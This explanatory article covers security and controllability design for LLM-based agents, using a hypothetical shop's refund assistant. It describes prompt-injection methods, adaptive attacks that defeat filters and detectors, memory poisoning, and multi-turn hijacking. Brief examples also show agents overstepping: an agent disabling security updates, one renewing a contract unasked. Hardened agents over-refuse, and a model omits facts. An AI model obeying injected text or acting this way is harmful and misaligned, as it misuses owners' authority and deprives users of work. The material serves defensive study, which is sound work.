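# Secure-by-design and controllability principles for applications built on language models

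## What secure by design and controllability mean for applications built on language models

Secure by design means building protection into a system's architecture and default settings from the start, on the assumption that someone will attack it. Controllability is the degree to which people can limit, watch, interrupt, correct and undo what a system does. Secure by design grew out of research on shared computers in the 1970s, and controllability grew out of control engineering. Since about 2023, governments and technology companies have urged developers to apply both to software that relies on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

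The advice has become more pressing because the software can do more. Early chatbots produced text, and people decided what to do with it. An LLM application, meaning the model together with the code, data and services around it, can now also query databases, send messages and pay out money. Engineers call it an agent when it chooses and carries out a sequence of such actions with limited human intervention. The security argument usually comes with a commercial one, that customers and staff trust a system its owner can control, so the owner can give it more valuable work and earn more from it.

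### The parts of an LLM application

A hypothetical online shop sells garden tools and runs a customer support assistant that reads incoming email, looks up orders, drafts replies and issues refunds. The assistant has six parts.

- The model, an LLM that the shop rents from a provider, takes in text and produces text. On its own it can neither open a mailbox nor move money.
- The system prompt is the standing text that the shop's developers write and the application places ahead of everything else: be polite, follow the returns policy, refund only orders that qualify.
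- Retrieved data is whatever the code fetches for the case at hand, such as the returns policy or an order record.
- Memory holds notes from earlier exchanges with the same customer, which the application supplies again next time.
- Tools are functions outside the model that the application lets it call. Here there are three: look up an order, save a draft reply, issue a refund.
- The surrounding code collects the email, assembles the prompt, carries out tool calls, holds the passwords and shows drafts to staff.

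Suppose a customer writes that order 4417 arrived with a cracked handle and asks for her money back. The code joins the system prompt, the returns policy and her email into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a structured request to look up order 4417. The code runs the database query, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This time the output is a request for a $38 refund, and after one more round it is a draft reply. The model only produces text, which ordinary code interprets as requests to the database or payment system, so a builder can insert a check before the code carries out a request.

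The assistant is allowed to read the support mailbox, the order database, the policy and its own notes. It is also allowed to save drafts for a member of staff to read and send, and to refund the card that paid for the order. In the simplest version, the lookup tool returns any customer's order, and the system issues a refund as soon as the model requests it.

Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes one such system, an open-source support and returns agent from Google. Its developers assumed that an attacker could manipulate the model, so they placed the safeguards outside it.

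### Secure by design, from 1975 to 2023

Security engineers still start from a list of eight principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which considered computers that many people used at once. Saltzer had drawn up five principles a year earlier from his work on Multics, an early time-sharing system, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012).

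Saltzer and Schroeder start from the difficulty of proving that a system is secure. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised use, so its builders would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, the paper offers principles that make flaws rarer and less serious. Four of them apply most directly to LLM applications.

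*Least privilege* means giving each program and user only the access that the task requires and, in current practice, only for as long as needed. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. For the shop, it would mean a lookup tool that returns only the orders of the customer who wrote in.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody soon complains. If the system instead allows everything its rules don't forbid, a mistake tends to let a bad request through, possibly without anyone noticing. A refund tool that pays only in listed cases is therefore safer than one that pays unless the case is on a forbidden list.

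*Complete mediation* means checking that every access to every object is authorized. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also requires designers to distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the protective part small and simple. Flaws that open an improper path rarely show up in ordinary use, so reviewers have to find them by reading the code line by line. A person can do this for fifty lines of refund rules but not for a model with billions of numerical parameters.

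The remaining four are open design (security should not depend on keeping the mechanism secret), separation of privilege (requiring two keys is safer than requiring one), least common mechanism (users should share as few mechanisms as possible) and psychological acceptability (protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly). *Defence in depth* means overlapping several protections so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. Nearly all guidance on AI now recommends it, but it is not among the eight principles. It is also in tension with economy of mechanism, since every added layer must be inspected and maintained.

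Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and practitioners have followed them unevenly. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of the profession, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a problem for LLM applications, which depend heavily on the two neglected principles. Nobody can inspect the model, so the code that checks its requests has to be simple and has to check all of them.

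In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other American agencies and partners abroad, began a programme called Secure by Design. It was new mostly in whom it asked to take responsibility. While the 1975 principles address the designer of a protection mechanism, CISA asked the executives of software companies to take ownership of their customers' security, be open about flaws and lead the effort from the top. In practice this meant shipping products without default passwords, including security features such as logging at no extra charge, and removing whole classes of vulnerability at the source instead of leaving customers to patch them one at a time. For an LLM application, two companies share this responsibility, because the provider builds the model and the shop builds everything around it. Even if the provider's model is well defended, the shop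 still decides what the refund tool will accept.

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, a class of vulnerability that CISA pressed companies to remove, shows what is different about language models. Programs use SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting a customer's text into the middle of a command, such as one to find all orders under a given name. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can end the name early, and the database then runs the rest as a separate command.

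Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately as a value. The value cannot change the structure of the command, so the database treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it looks like SQL. Developers who use these queries consistently do not have to recognise attacks.

An LLM has no such second channel. The system prompt, the returns policy, the customer's email and the result of the last tool call reach it as one sequence of text. The application can mark where the email begins and ends, but the model has only learned to treat those marks as significant, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Training can make the model follow the marks more often but doesn't guarantee that it will. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, acknowledge that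 current LLM architectures do not rigorously separate instructions from untrusted input within a prompt. A prompt has no equivalent of the processor bit that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, which shows whether the supervisor program or an ordinary user program is running. Hardware checks that bit, and a user program can switch it on only by handing control to the supervisor.

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions in text that a language model reads cause it to depart from its intended task. For example, a customer emails a shop to ask when her watering can will arrive, and adds that any answer should open with two lines of verse about tulips. The shop's assistant drafts a reply that opens with the verse. The result is harmless, but the customer had no authority to change the assistant's behaviour, and an instruction about refunds could work the same way. Security researchers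 call the attack indirect when, as here, the instructions arrive in material that the application processes, such as an email or a web page, rather than from the person in charge of the application.

The shop cannot simply delete every instruction from incoming mail, because some, such as "Please refund order 4417," are requests the assistant is supposed to carry out. Whether it should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what that person is allowed to request. A customer may ask for her own money back but may not rewrite the returns policy. When a program queries a database, it has already fixed which part is the command, whereas a language model has to infer which instructions are authorized from wording that an attacker may have chosen.

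This undermines complete mediation. The payment system receives a refund request with the assistant's credentials, but it cannot check whether the shop's policy or a stranger's sentence produced it. An assistant misled this way is what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its authority. Least privilege is less affected, and it matters more than before. If the owner cannot be sure who is steering the assistant at a given moment, the sensible limit on its permissions is what the shop could tolerate an attacker doing with them.

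Agents are at greater risk because they work in a loop. Each tool result goes back into the prompt, so each round gives an attacker another chance to inject instructions. Memory can prolong the effect. Díaz and colleagues point out that an application may store an injected instruction as a "fact" and supply it again in an unrelated conversation weeks later. They sort the resulting harm into rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and add that rogue actions don't require an attacker. For example, an assistant asked to "email Mike about the project update" may pick the wrong Mike.

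### What controllability means

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, formally defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, the system must be able to represent its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes as a result.

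Each condition can fail on its own. The shop might keep a complete log of refunds but have no way to halt them, or it might have a stop button but no view of what the assistant is doing, so staff wouldn't know when to press it. ISO/IEC also define an "out of control" state, in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, and list a broken connection and exhausted resources among its causes. A server that stalled with two hundred refunds in its queue would be out of control in this sense, even if nobody had acted maliciously.

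Under the standard, a controller may be a person or "another external agent", which can be a piece of software, so a system can meet the definition of controllability without any human involvement. ISO and IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so the oversight itself must still be arranged. ISO/IEC (2022) call a system autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention or control. By that definition, the support assistant is automated, even if its vendor calls it autonomous.

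According to *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), people must be able to direct, oversee, intervene in and override a system, which requires an interface they can understand, awareness of the situation and the authority to make the final decision. An employee who can see a wrong refund but needs a manager's consent to press the button that stops it has less control than the button makes it seem, because the manager makes the final decision.

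A demand for control can also go too far. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give designers too little guidance, because companies adopt AI to reduce the need for human input. Requiring people to control an entire interaction would cancel that benefit. The alternative is to let people intervene when it matters, without constant monitoring or routine correction. This seems the more useful reading for a shop that receives thousands of emails a day, though it leaves open how anyone will know when intervention matters.

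For agents in particular, Díaz and colleagues propose three principles, and these come closest to a design brief.

- Agents must have well-defined human controllers. The system has to tell an authorised user's instructions from all other input, and should ask for explicit confirmation before critical or irreversible actions.
- Agents must have limited powers. This extends least privilege: permissions should follow the current purpose and the user's present intent, and an agent must not be able to raise its own. While the support assistant answers a question about delivery dates, for instance, the refund tool need not be available at all.
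- Agents' actions, and where feasible their planning, must be observable. Logs should capture inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, and each action should carry a description of its nature, for example whether it only reads data or changes something.

The first principle requires a separation that, according to the same authors, current models do not rigorously provide. The shop therefore has to enforce it outside the model. For example, it can give staff a separate channel for commands and have the code treat everything from the mailbox as untrusted text, meaning text that the owner did not write and cannot vouch for.

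Controllability here means control over what a system does. Researchers on text generation also use the word for the ability to steer the tone, length or topic of a model's output, and another ISO/IEC standard treats "user controllability" as an aspect of usability, centred on the interface. These properties are useful but differ from control over actions. The shop may make its assistant courteous and brief while the refund tool still accepts any order and any amount. Conversely, a refund tool that refuses anything above the price of the order enforces that limit however the model writes. Control over text and control over actions do overlap, because sending a reply is itself an action, and a reply that includes another customer's address does harm as soon as it is sent. Preventing that harm requires control over whether the reply is sent and what data can reach the draft.

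### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, brings the two principles together. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency of the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes, because an agent still runs on ordinary software and networks. They also group the risks of agents under five headings.

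Privilege risks come first, because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. In the agencies' scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's authority and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker did everything under the agent's trusted identity.

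The scenario for design and configuration risks resembles the garden shop example. An agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account details. Its owner has added a third-party scheduling component without reviewing its privileges, and the system checks permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component uses the remembered permissions to reach sensitive account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder described this flaw half a century earlier, when they expressed suspicion of remembered permission checks.

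Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected or harmful ways, with or without an attacker. For example, an agent whose goal is to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside data, because one component's error can become the next one's input and spread. Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through so many steps, and leaves such long and fragmented logs, that nobody can tell which part of the system caused a failure such as a bad payment.

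The agencies arrange their advice by stage of the lifecycle. The last column below applies it to the shop.

| Stage | Main advice | For the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Give each agent its own verifiable identity; build in points where people can monitor, approve, interrupt and reverse; overlap several controls | Separate the component that reads email from the one that issues refunds |
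| Development | Test with hostile inputs in a sandbox; validate inputs; log by default; allow only approved tools; provide a way to roll back | Run malicious emails against a dummy payment system |
| Deployment | Model the threats; start with little access and widen it in steps; make the agent stop and escalate when uncertain | Begin with drafts only, and add small refunds later |
| Operation | Monitor internal steps as well as outputs; require human approval for high-impact actions; check authority afresh for each request | Have staff approve large refunds |

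Under the operating advice, system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. If the agent decided, an injected instruction could include the claim that no approval is needed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should put resilience ahead of efficiency until standards mature. They probably intend the limit on tasks as a strong default and expect an owner to justify each exception, because the same document explains how to govern high-impact actions and how to widen an agent's autonomy in stages. Read literally, the limit would rule out the garden shop's assistant, which moves money and reads personal data.

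The guidance is evidence of what six well-informed agencies agree on, but it does not rank its recommendations or contain measurements of how much any of them reduces risk. Some of the advice, such as having a second agent check new tasks against policy, relies on a component that may be vulnerable to the same manipulation as the one it checks. The agencies acknowledge that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real conditions.

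### Security and control among the properties of a trustworthy system

Whether controlled systems earn trust depends on what trust should rest on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as a condition for the rest. Controllability is not on the list, but it supports several of the characteristics, especially safety and accountability. ISO/IEC similarly describe controllability as a property that helps to establish trust.

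A support assistant can meet every requirement described so far and still give a wrong answer. Suppose a shop accepts returns for thirty days, but the assistant tells a customer that the limit is fourteen. No attacker was involved, the assistant stayed within its permissions, the log is complete, and a hurried employee approved the draft. The customer still loses a refund that the shop owed her. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat such errors as a risk in their own right, because LLMs often produce plausible answers when they lack the relevant knowledge, and even an agent with access to the correct documents may rely on its training data without any sign of this in the output.

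Unfairness can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the policy allows a goodwill refund of up to $20, and the assistant offers it more readily to customers who write fluent English. Each payment is within the limit and would pass an audit. Only a comparison across many customers would reveal the pattern, and neither a permission check nor a stop button makes that comparison. Once someone has found the pattern, controllability lets the shop suspend the goodwill refunds, correct the rule and pay the customers it passed over.

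## Protection inside the model: instructions, filters and training

The customer who wanted two lines of verse about tulips got them because the model couldn't reliably distinguish her request from the shop's instructions. Developers can address this weakness by ranking the sources of instructions in the prompt, screening the text that enters and leaves the model, and choosing a model whose provider has trained it to ignore instructions from unauthorized sources. These measures make the model less likely to request a wrong refund, but they don't change what happens if it does.

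### Ranking the sources of instructions

When the application sends text to the model, it labels each piece with its source, such as system prompt, user or tool result. The provider has trained the model on examples in which these sources conflict, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes such instruction hierarchies as training that gives more weight to text whose position or marker identifies it as trusted.

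The developer is responsible for giving each text the right rank. The shop's returns policy goes in the system prompt, and the customer's email goes at the bottom of the ranking, as material to read. The developer can also use the system prompt to tell the assistant that the text between two marks is a customer's email, and that it should act only on requests about that customer's own orders. Microsoft uses a form of this marking called spotlighting, together with hardened system prompts and an input classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

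All this adds a few paragraphs to the shop's prompt, which it pays for on every call, and requires some retesting whenever the provider changes the model. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Existing attacks that were not tailored to the model's instruction hierarchy got past it 68% of the time on one benchmark and 75% on another.

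Newer models do far better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays figures that OpenAI published in October 2026, showing 99.99% robustness against direct attempts to override the ranking and 97.13% against indirect injection. Attacks therefore succeed about once in 10,000 attempts when they come from the person addressing the model, and about once in 35 when they are in material the model reads. The second rate is more relevant to the support assistant, which reads strangers' email all day.

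Ranking instructions also helps only when they conflict. If a stranger emails to ask for a refund on order 4417 in terms that the policy allows, the email doesn't contradict the system prompt, so the model has no higher-ranked instruction to refuse the refund.

### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A classifier is a program, usually itself a trained model, that sorts text into categories. An input classifier reads the email before the main model does and scores how much it resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the application discards the email, removes the suspicious part or hands the case to a member of staff. An output classifier does the same for the main model's output, and might stop a tool call that looks dangerous or a draft that contains another customer's address.

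A stricter filter threshold catches more attacks but also holds up more honest customers. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 emails a day, five of them malicious, and its filter catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of honest mail. The filter will stop four or five attacks a day and hold up about 50 honest customers.

How the application handles flagged text also matters. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes tests by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They put a detector called PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags, in front of an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Under one kind of attack, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than the researchers' own defence, but the agent completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks because PromptGuard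 discarded the data it needed along with the attack.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports better results. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a document of test results released with the model in July, describes a test of what the company calls probes, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. When the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) without the probes, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. With the probes on, those figures fell to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. The same probes did much less for Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The attacker's success rate per attempt fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The rise is probably noise,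 but the Mythos 5 results give little evidence that the probes are a strong filter.

Filtering both the model's inputs and its outputs worked best. In browser tests, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws) had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Against Opus 5 alone, with extended thinking, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. When Anthropic switched on its auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, none did.

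Opus 5 and two filters, running together inside Anthropic's own product, had zero failures in 129 environments, though the headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model. A company that builds its own application on the model doesn't necessarily get those filters. The result is also weaker than it looks. Even if the environments were a random sample of real situations, a system with a true failure rate of 2% per environment would have no failures in 129 about 7% of the time.

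Filters can also have weaknesses that standard tests don't reveal. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks on another benchmark. When attackers adapted their attacks to the detector, it missed all of them. A filter that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

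### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Adversarial training changes how a model responds to instructions planted in the material it reads. The developer plants instructions in emails, web pages and other material, has an agent work through them, and keeps the instructions that the agent follows. It then runs the model on those cases again and rewards it for completing the user's task while ignoring the planted instruction. For a large commercial model, the provider pays for this training, and the shop benefits from it by renting the model.

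Finding enough attacks by hand is slow, so developers have automated it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses in its other models before release. OpenAI's latest models already scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further improvement.

Training a model on more attacks does not guarantee a better defence, however. The Waterloo team and its colleagues ran two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks on 40 tasks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of the 40 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's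 in 11.

The researchers think at least part of the explanation is that the tools had rediscovered a few tricks in thousands of wordings, so the model learned to resist those tricks and little else. A difference of eight tasks is small, and the team had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already broke them on the unprotected model. But the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four set-ups. A vendor's count of the attacks it trained against therefore gives a buyer little assurance.

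Training can also make a model too cautious. Agents hardened by standard methods sometimes learn to stop whenever data looks suspicious, which blocks the attack but also leaves the user's request unfinished. To avoid this, the same researchers built PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Their hardened model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attacks over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

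Measures against prompt injection may also cause a model to leave out information that users need. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, Anthropic describes two isolated cases in which early versions left relevant facts out of their answers. In one, the model found a fictional note from an earlier model and did not mention it. Anthropic's best explanation is that this was a side effect of its measures against prompt injection. Similarly, if the shop's assistant has learned to disregard odd text in emails, it could omit an odd sentence that staff need to see.

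### Where the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from

The most quoted figures on model resistance to attacks also concern Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. Narisetty and colleagues say these results come from agentic coding, where the attacks were generated by Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan.

That looks like a mix-up between two tests in the same document. Anthropic's coding table for Opus 4.5 gives success rates of 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200 attempts with extended thinking, and 0.7% and 17.5% without it. The results at one, ten and one hundred attempts come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark for tool use. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also attributes all three figures to Gray Swan's benchmark.

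The correction makes the figures more relevant to a support assistant, because the benchmark includes breaches of confidentiality and unauthorised payments. It also explains why the figures are so high. Thousands of expert red-teamers had refined attacks against leading models in an open arena, and Gray Swan kept the ones that worked on several models, so even a single attempt used an unusually strong attack. Other models did worse on the benchmark, with success rates at one hundred attempts of 87.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 92% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Bathgate's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*.

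### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker whose email fails can usually send another. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 4.7%, that is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for one hundred. The measured rates of 33.6% and 63.0% are lower, so the attempts were not both independent and equally likely to succeed.

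The most likely reason is that the cases differ. An average of 4.7% can combine situations where attempts often succeed with others where they almost never do, and a hundred attempts in a resistant case add little to the total. Attempts may also be alike, so that a model that resists one also resists similar ones.

The data can't support the conclusion that the curve levels off and that 63% is near the ceiling. Two invented mixtures of cases show why. In mixture A, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases, and the rest are immune. In mixture B, each attempt has a 7.9% chance of success in 59% of cases and a 0.1% chance in the rest.

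| Attempts | Measured | Identical, independent attempts | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | no data | 100% | 63% | 85% |

Both mixtures fit the measurements about equally well, but their predictions for a thousand attempts differ by 22 percentage points. A test that stops at one hundred attempts cannot distinguish a case that is immune from one that is hard to break. The benchmark also used a fixed set of attacks, and a real attacker may have better ones.

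Measured results differ from the formula in other tests too. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 working in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but the measured figure after 200 was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts. An application's owner therefore needs results for the kind of work the application does, because a score from another setting may be far too high or too low.

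In a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers who adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of twelve published model-level defences. For many of the twelve, the rates had originally been reported as near zero. This result does not show whether rules enforced outside the model hold up better under such attacks.

Anthropic notes, however, that its adaptive tests let the attacker optimise directly against the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the deployment and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair argument for a shop that monitors its mailbox, but a weaker one for a shop that doesn't. It is also weaker because an attacker can often practise on the same commercial model elsewhere.

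### Results for the models of 2026

Anthropic no longer reports the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. Gray Swan built the replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, with several model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Red-teamers attacked models in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and work in graphical interfaces, trying to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

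In December 2026 Gray Swan also launched a public tracker that compares models from different developers. It includes Google's Gemini 4 and several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Developer | Success at 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic |
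| Muse Spark | Meta | not given | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not given | 2.3% | iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | not given | 64.7% | Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | not given | 94.3% | iAfrica |

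Small gaps in the table mean little. Anthropic and the tracker may have used different sets of attacks, so 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon do not show which model is more resistant. In the tracker, Google's models came first, with Anthropic's close behind. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. The large gaps do matter. A shop that switched from Gemini 4 Argon to Nemotron would go from a model that resists nearly all of these attackers to one that nearly all of them can hijack.

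OpenAI's numbers can't be compared directly with those in the table. The 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol is a robustness score on OpenAI's own test, where higher is better. According to VentureBeat, the tests in the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, covered one setting, the connectors that link the model to outside services, and used attacks OpenAI already knew. A score on known attacks gives little idea of how the model would fare against new ones.

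Comparing results in system cards from different years is also risky, because the attacker may have changed. Shade broke 10.0% of cases within 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5, probably because Shade improved rather than because the newer model is weaker. In the 2026 coding test, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, over twelve times its rate against Opus 5.

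Most of these tests plant an instruction in a document, but a customer can also reply to the assistant. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single hostile prompts with conversations in which the attacker keeps adjusting. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that conversations raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4, from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 and from 18.1% to 73.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco attacked the bare models directly, so these rates don't apply to injected emails. The increase still suggests a risk for an assistant that remembers earlier exchanges with the same customer.

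### Whether the model counts as a control

In December 2025 OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Narisetty et al.). Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 was not immune, and that determined attackers with enough time would probably succeed more often than attacks did in testing.

Some security engineers conclude that the model should not count as a control at all. "The model is never the control," say Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Their guidance, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, is that ordinary software has to enforce the limits, for instance with a filter that withholds records the user is not authorised to see, because an attacker can persuade an agent to ignore its prompt. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*,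 by the security consultancy NCC Group, treats guardrails as supplementary at best, like the firewalls that screen traffic to a website whose own code should already be safe.

Narisetty and colleagues agree that no amount of training or filtering is a guarantee, but they still see these defences as useful as one layer among several, because they reduce the number of incidents. The two positions are compatible, and the shop's numbers show where each applies.

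Suppose attackers send the shop 1,000 malicious emails in a year, each seeking a $38 refund, and Gray Swan's single-attempt success rates apply to the shop. At the 3.1% measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, the shop would pay 31 wrong refunds, or $1,178. At the 0.2% measured for Opus 5, it would pay two, or $76, so the better model is worth having. But if a single success exposed the entire customer list, two successes would do about as much harm as 31, and the shop could rely only on limiting what the assistant can access.

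## Limiting what the application can reach and do

A few more lines of code can restrict the garden shop's lookup tool to the orders of the customer who wrote in. The restriction still works after the model has started to follow an attacker's instructions, so the attacker's email gets him a list of his own purchases instead of the records of all 40,000 customers.

Engineers set most of these limits before the application runs, by choosing which accounts it logs in with, which tools it can call and which computers it can contact. Code can also check each action at run time, but it has far less to check if the application starts with little access.

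### Identity and credentials

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own identity and its own cryptographic keys. An organisation should keep a registry of its agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. If a shop instead gives its assistant an employee's login, which is the quickest way to connect it to a payment system, the payment log shows the employee's name against every refund the assistant issues, and the shop can't cut the assistant off without locking the employee out too. Attackers can steal keys that an organisation shares between agents or never changes, and monitoring tools then mistake the thief for a trusted agent.

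A login establishes who is making a request, but not whether the requested action is authorized. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to renew it.

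OpenAI therefore recommends credentials tied to a task. When the customer with the cracked handle writes in, the shop's code would open a task record for her case and exchange it for a temporary credential. This credential would only let the assistant read her orders, and it would expire after, say, ten minutes. The code keeps the credential out of the text the model reads, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

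Short-lived credentials also help after an incident, because stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials that other services already hold, as OpenAI points out. Revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Hosting platforms don't necessarily narrow access automatically. On Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, AWS applies one set of permissions to everything an agent does. To limit a single task further, the developer has to make the agent request separate temporary credentials.

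### Narrow tools instead of general ones

A general payment tool takes an account number and an amount, so an attacker who hijacked the assistant could use it to empty the shop's account. The shop's refund tool could instead take only an order number, look up the price itself and refund the card used for the purchase. The attacker could then profit only from orders he had paid for, for example by getting a refund on a $38 trowel and keeping it.

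Some developers supply broad tools alongside narrow ones and let the model choose. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Any of the six tools supplied with each task could complete it, but three had more access than the task required. Six of the models used one of these three tools in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

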